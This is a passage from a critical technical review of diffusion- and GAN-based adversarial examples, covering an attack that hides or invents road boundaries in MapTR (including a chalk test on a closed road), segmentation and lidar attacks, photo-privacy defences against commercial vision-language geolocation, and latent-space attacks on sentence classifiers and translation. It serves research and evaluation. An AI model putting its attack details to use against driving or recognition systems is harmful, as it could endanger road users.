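The paper calls this inversion, but it draws $\epsilon$ at random, whereas DDIM inversion computes the noise that would reproduce the picture. The noise stays fixed while PGD takes 30 steps on $\delta$. The generator, a version of Stable Diffusion trained on street scenes, runs only the last 6 of 20 denoising steps, so it can rearrange the scene only slightly. It also receives one road plan for all six views, to keep the lanes in place.

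To hide boundaries, the search lowers MapTR's confidence in its lines and scatters the points that make them up. To create a false one, it picks the candidate lines nearest a chosen place, such as 6 metres ahead, raises MapTR's confidence that they are boundaries, and pulls their points into a line across the road.

The search could also warp buildings or the sky, which no attacker could do to a real street. An optional term in the loss discourages this with CLIP. If $V$ is CLIP's image encoder and $w$ is its encoding of the phrase "a road with shadows", the term is

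$$1-\cos\big(V(x')-V(x),\,w\big)+0.5\max\big(0,\cos(V(x')-V(x),\,n)\big),$$

where $n$ encodes a phrase about distorted cars, warped buildings and an unnatural sky. The term favours changes that point towards shadows and penalises those that point towards $n$, but it forbids nothing. It made no difference to the share of boundaries hidden, and raised the number of invented ones from about 1.9 to 2.1 per scene. The main injection results come from runs without it.

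The table gives the average number of boundaries MapTR detected per scene, over 100 scenes for each goal. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it.

| Images | Hiding, pixel PGD | Hiding, MIRAGE | Inventing, MIRAGE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 8.14 | 8.14 | 8.97 |
| Attacked | 2.28 | 3.44 | 10.89 |
| Attacked, then JPEG compression | 5.45 | 4.35 | 10.76 |
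| Attacked, then median filter | 7.01 | 5.12 | 10.29 |
| Attacked, then DiffPure | 6.99 | 4.97 | 9.42 |

The pixel attack hid 72.0% of the boundaries and MIRAGE hid 57.7%, but a simple filter restored most of those hidden by the pixel attack. More of MIRAGE's changes survived filtering and purification, as with other diffusion attacks, although DiffPure removed most of the false boundaries. When the pixel attack was used to add false boundaries, it instead lowered the boundary count by 1.82.

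These are counts of lines, so they don't show that an invented boundary appeared where the attacker wanted it. Some of the hidden boundaries may also be a side effect of redrawing the scene. In a test on three scenes, cutting the limit on $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.08 reduced the share of boundaries hidden only from 54.5% to 45.5%. Either MapTR is sensitive to very slight changes, or it already misses many boundaries when the generator redraws a street with no attack. Results for scenes redrawn with $\delta=0$ would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include them.

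The paper also reports that hiding boundaries corrupted 96% of planned routes, counting any route whose cost rose at all. An adversarial patch placed beside the road corrupted 95% by the same measure, although it hid only 19.2% of the boundaries. The share of routes that left the road is more informative. It was 52% for MIRAGE, 55% for the pixel attack and 39% for the patch, compared with 24% and 28% in two groups of 50 unaltered scenes chosen because MapTR did especially badly on them.

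### Could the street exist?

If an attacker can cast a real shadow on a road, the correct map stays the same because the shadow doesn't move the road's edges. A generated street exists only in the image, so if the generator paints over a boundary, MapTR's map is correct without it. The road plan makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Invented boundaries raise a similar doubt, since the paper attributes MIRAGE's success to the generator drawing features that look like boundaries, and a driver might see an edge there too.

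To check plausibility, the MIRAGE paper had two small vision-language models judge whether 200 images of each kind looked realistic. They accepted 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's images, 97% and 99% of the originals, and 52% and 28% of the pixel attack's. The study used no human judges, and the two models hardly agreed about individual images, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.12 and 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper attributes this to both models accepting nearly everything, which can depress kappa, but that is a poor explanation for the pixel attack's images, many of which the models rejected. The ranking of the attacks is more trustworthy than the percentages.

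The six pictures also have to be consistent with one another. Each camera has its own $\delta$, and nothing forces a shadow in the front view to continue into the adjacent view, so six individually realistic pictures may together show a street that could not exist.

The team ran one physical test, on a private road closed to traffic. They recorded the road, ran MIRAGE with the phrase "patterns on the ground", and traced the main shapes onto the asphalt in chalk. With the pattern meant to hide boundaries, MapTR no longer detected the centre divider but still found both boundaries. With the other pattern, it drew a pedestrian crossing around the car and a fragment of a boundary on the right. Chalk marks can evidently change the map. But the test is weak evidence that the search found especially harmful patterns, because the team tried only one pattern for each goal and no arbitrary chalk marks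 for comparison, and MapTR had missed at least one line in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered samples.

### A label for every pixel

In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, building and so on. Some generators do the reverse and produce an image from a label map. If the generator follows the map, the tester has the correct label for every pixel.

*AdvSPADE* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2019) trains a GAN of this kind to generate street scenes, with an extra loss term that rewards pictures the victim network segments badly. As in Dunn's attack on classifiers, this training adapts the generator's weights to the victim. A picture counts as adversarial only if the victim gets more than 95% of the pixels wrong, and 84.4% of the street scenes met this standard.

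The threshold makes the advantage over pixel attacks look larger than it is. Mean intersection over union (mIoU), another common score, is the number of pixels that both the network and the label map assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over the classes. The victim scored 0.756 on real photographs, 0.620 on ordinary generated ones and 0.010 on the adversarial ones. PGD with a limit of 8/255, applied to ordinary generated pictures, lowered the score almost as far, to 0.022, with a similar FID. Yet only 43.4% of the PGD pictures passed the 95% threshold. Small errors that could be fatal also fall below the threshold, since a pedestrian may fill only 1% of a picture.

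Having people label every pixel would take too long, so Shen and colleagues showed workers a picture and a label map and asked whether they matched. Half the pairs were mismatched. The workers answered correctly for 94.4% of the street scenes and 98.0% of the pictures from a more varied collection. This confirms that the pictures still showed the right scene overall, but a worker could easily miss a car that had been replaced by a patch of road.

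Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, apply guidance to lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. They arrange each scan as an image of 64 by 1,024 pixels, in which every pixel value is a distance. A diffusion model generates the scan from a label map. From halfway through the denoising, each step also moves the latent array along the gradient $g_t$ of a surrogate's segmentation loss:

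$$z_{t-1}\leftarrow z_{t-1}+s\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}.$$

Starting after a quarter of the steps instead made the attack stronger but the scans less realistic.

With $s=6$, the attack lowered the surrogate's mIoU by 46.8% and a second network's by 40.1%. But both networks did very badly on generated scans even without the attack, with mIoUs of 9.2 and 18.9 out of 100, so the surrogate's mIoU fell from 9.2 to about 4.9. The scores for cars are easier to interpret because they started higher. They fell from 42.1 to 5.8 for the surrogate and from 68.5 to 31.3 for the second network.

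Bouras and colleagues point out that their attack transfers better than a weak version of SegPGD, a form of PGD designed for segmentation. A slightly stronger version, with a limit of 0.016, damages both networks more than their attack does, lowering the scores by 91.6% and 60.0%, and its scans have about the same realism score. These results give little reason to prefer the diffusion attack for finding errors.

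Physical tests would be harder for lidar than for a camera. A shadow can change a camera's pixels, but a lidar pixel changes only if the laser measures a different distance. An attacker would have to move or add surfaces, or interfere with the sensor. The generated scans also don't start from a real street, so an attacker would have no particular place to alter.

### Altering one's own photographs

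The same methods can protect people who post portraits, by changing the picture so that friends still recognise them but face-recognition software does not. Earlier tools did this with GANs that changed make-up or facial attributes. *DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and Chellappa, 2023) uses an autoencoder with a diffusion model, and changes the face by altering the autoencoder's code for it. Its pictures take longer to make because the diffusion model needs many steps. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) steers the denoising so that the software matches the picture to another person, and adds a term that preserves the structure of the face.

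Protection is harder than testing. A tester needs to find only one error, but a person who posts a photograph needs every system that might examine it to fail, including systems that don't exist yet. Copies stay online, and the photograph's owner can't update them.

The background of a photograph can also reveal where someone lives, because vision-language models can infer a location from buildings, plants and light. In September 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, presented a defence that uses GeoCLIP as its surrogate. GeoCLIP has an encoder $V$ for images and another, $A$, for coordinates, trained so that a photograph and its location have similar encodings. The defence picks a false location $G'$ and, at each denoising step, adjusts the latent array to increase

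$$\cos\big(V(x_t),A(G')\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the decoded picture. Two further terms keep surfaces smooth and edges in place. Here the correct output is a pair of coordinates, which editing the picture can't change, and $D$ is the distance in kilometres. What has to stay fixed is whatever makes the photograph worth sharing.

The team tested five commercial models on everyday photographs of people in private places. The table shows the share of photographs that each model located to within a given distance, before and after protection.

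| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% → 2.3% | 59.3% → 33.2% | 89.3% → 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% → 4.3% | 50.6% → 33.3% | 86.7% → 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% → 2.3% | 56.8% → 35.6% | 80.0% → 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% → 3.0% | 61.1% → 46.4% | 98.6% → 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% → 0.0% | 29.8% → 18.2% | 76.3% → 51.4% |

The diffusion-based defence often hides the neighbourhood but much less often the city or region. At 25 km, an existing pixel-based defence did as well or better against three of the five models. The diffusion-based defence produces better-looking pictures, though, and three raters gave them more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and for similarity to the originals.

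Wang and colleagues also tested whether the protection still works after the pictures are processed. Resizing and JPEG compression, which many websites apply anyway, left the average error about the same or slightly larger, but Claude Opus 4.5 located 10% of the pictures within 1 km, up from none. Purification weakened the protection more. It cut GPT-5's average error from 194 to 50 km and let Claude Opus 4.5 locate 13.3% of the pictures within 1 km, compared with 20.0% for purified pictures that had no protection. All five models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

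For stronger protection, the team offers a version that redraws houses, trees and plants. This can hide the country in some cases, but it removes evidence from the picture instead of misleading the model, and the owner may not want the background changed.

### Sentences

Text has no equivalent of a faint pixel change, because the smallest edit replaces a whole word or character. Zhao and colleagues got around this by extending their latent search for images to sentences. An encoder turns a sentence into a continuous code, an inverter maps that code to a point in a 100-dimensional Gaussian latent space, and the attack samples nearby points. A decoder turns each sampled point back into words, so the sentence changes in discrete steps even though the latent point can move smoothly.

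The attack targeted classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one contradictory pair, the first sentence had a man grilling and the second had him walking his dog. When the attack changed the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog", one classifier wrongly answered that the first sentence implied it. Against the most accurate classifier, the attack had to change the sentence more and produced "A man is winning a race", which has little to do with the original.

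As with the MNIST digits, the adversarial examples for the better classifier were less faithful to the originals. In a pilot study with 20 pairs and four responses to each question, people judged 81% of the sentences similar to the original for a weaker classifier, but only 58% for the strongest.

Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, tried to keep the changed code closer to the codes of real sentences. Some of their original and altered sentences differ by a single word, such as "There is a group here" and "There is a group there". Raters judged 83.7% of the new sentences to be sound, but only 60.4% to be similar in meaning to the originals, and Dia and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning sometimes changes. A short distance between codes can't guarantee the same meaning, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while changing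 little else. The researchers therefore checked by hand whether the original label still applied before counting an attack as successful.

Translation has no fixed list of labels, and a sentence can have many good translations, so Zhao and colleagues define an error with a probing function, which tests one property of the output. They looked for English sentences with two verbs whose German translation contained only one. In October 2017, Google Translate kept both verbs in a sentence about people sitting and eating in a dim restaurant, but dropped "eating" when the search changed the setting to a living room. The test compares the German with the new English sentence, so the attack doesn't have to preserve the original sentence's meaning. A probing function can miss every other kind of error, but it gives a definite result without a reference translation. Specific questions similarly allow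 definite answers in visual question answering.
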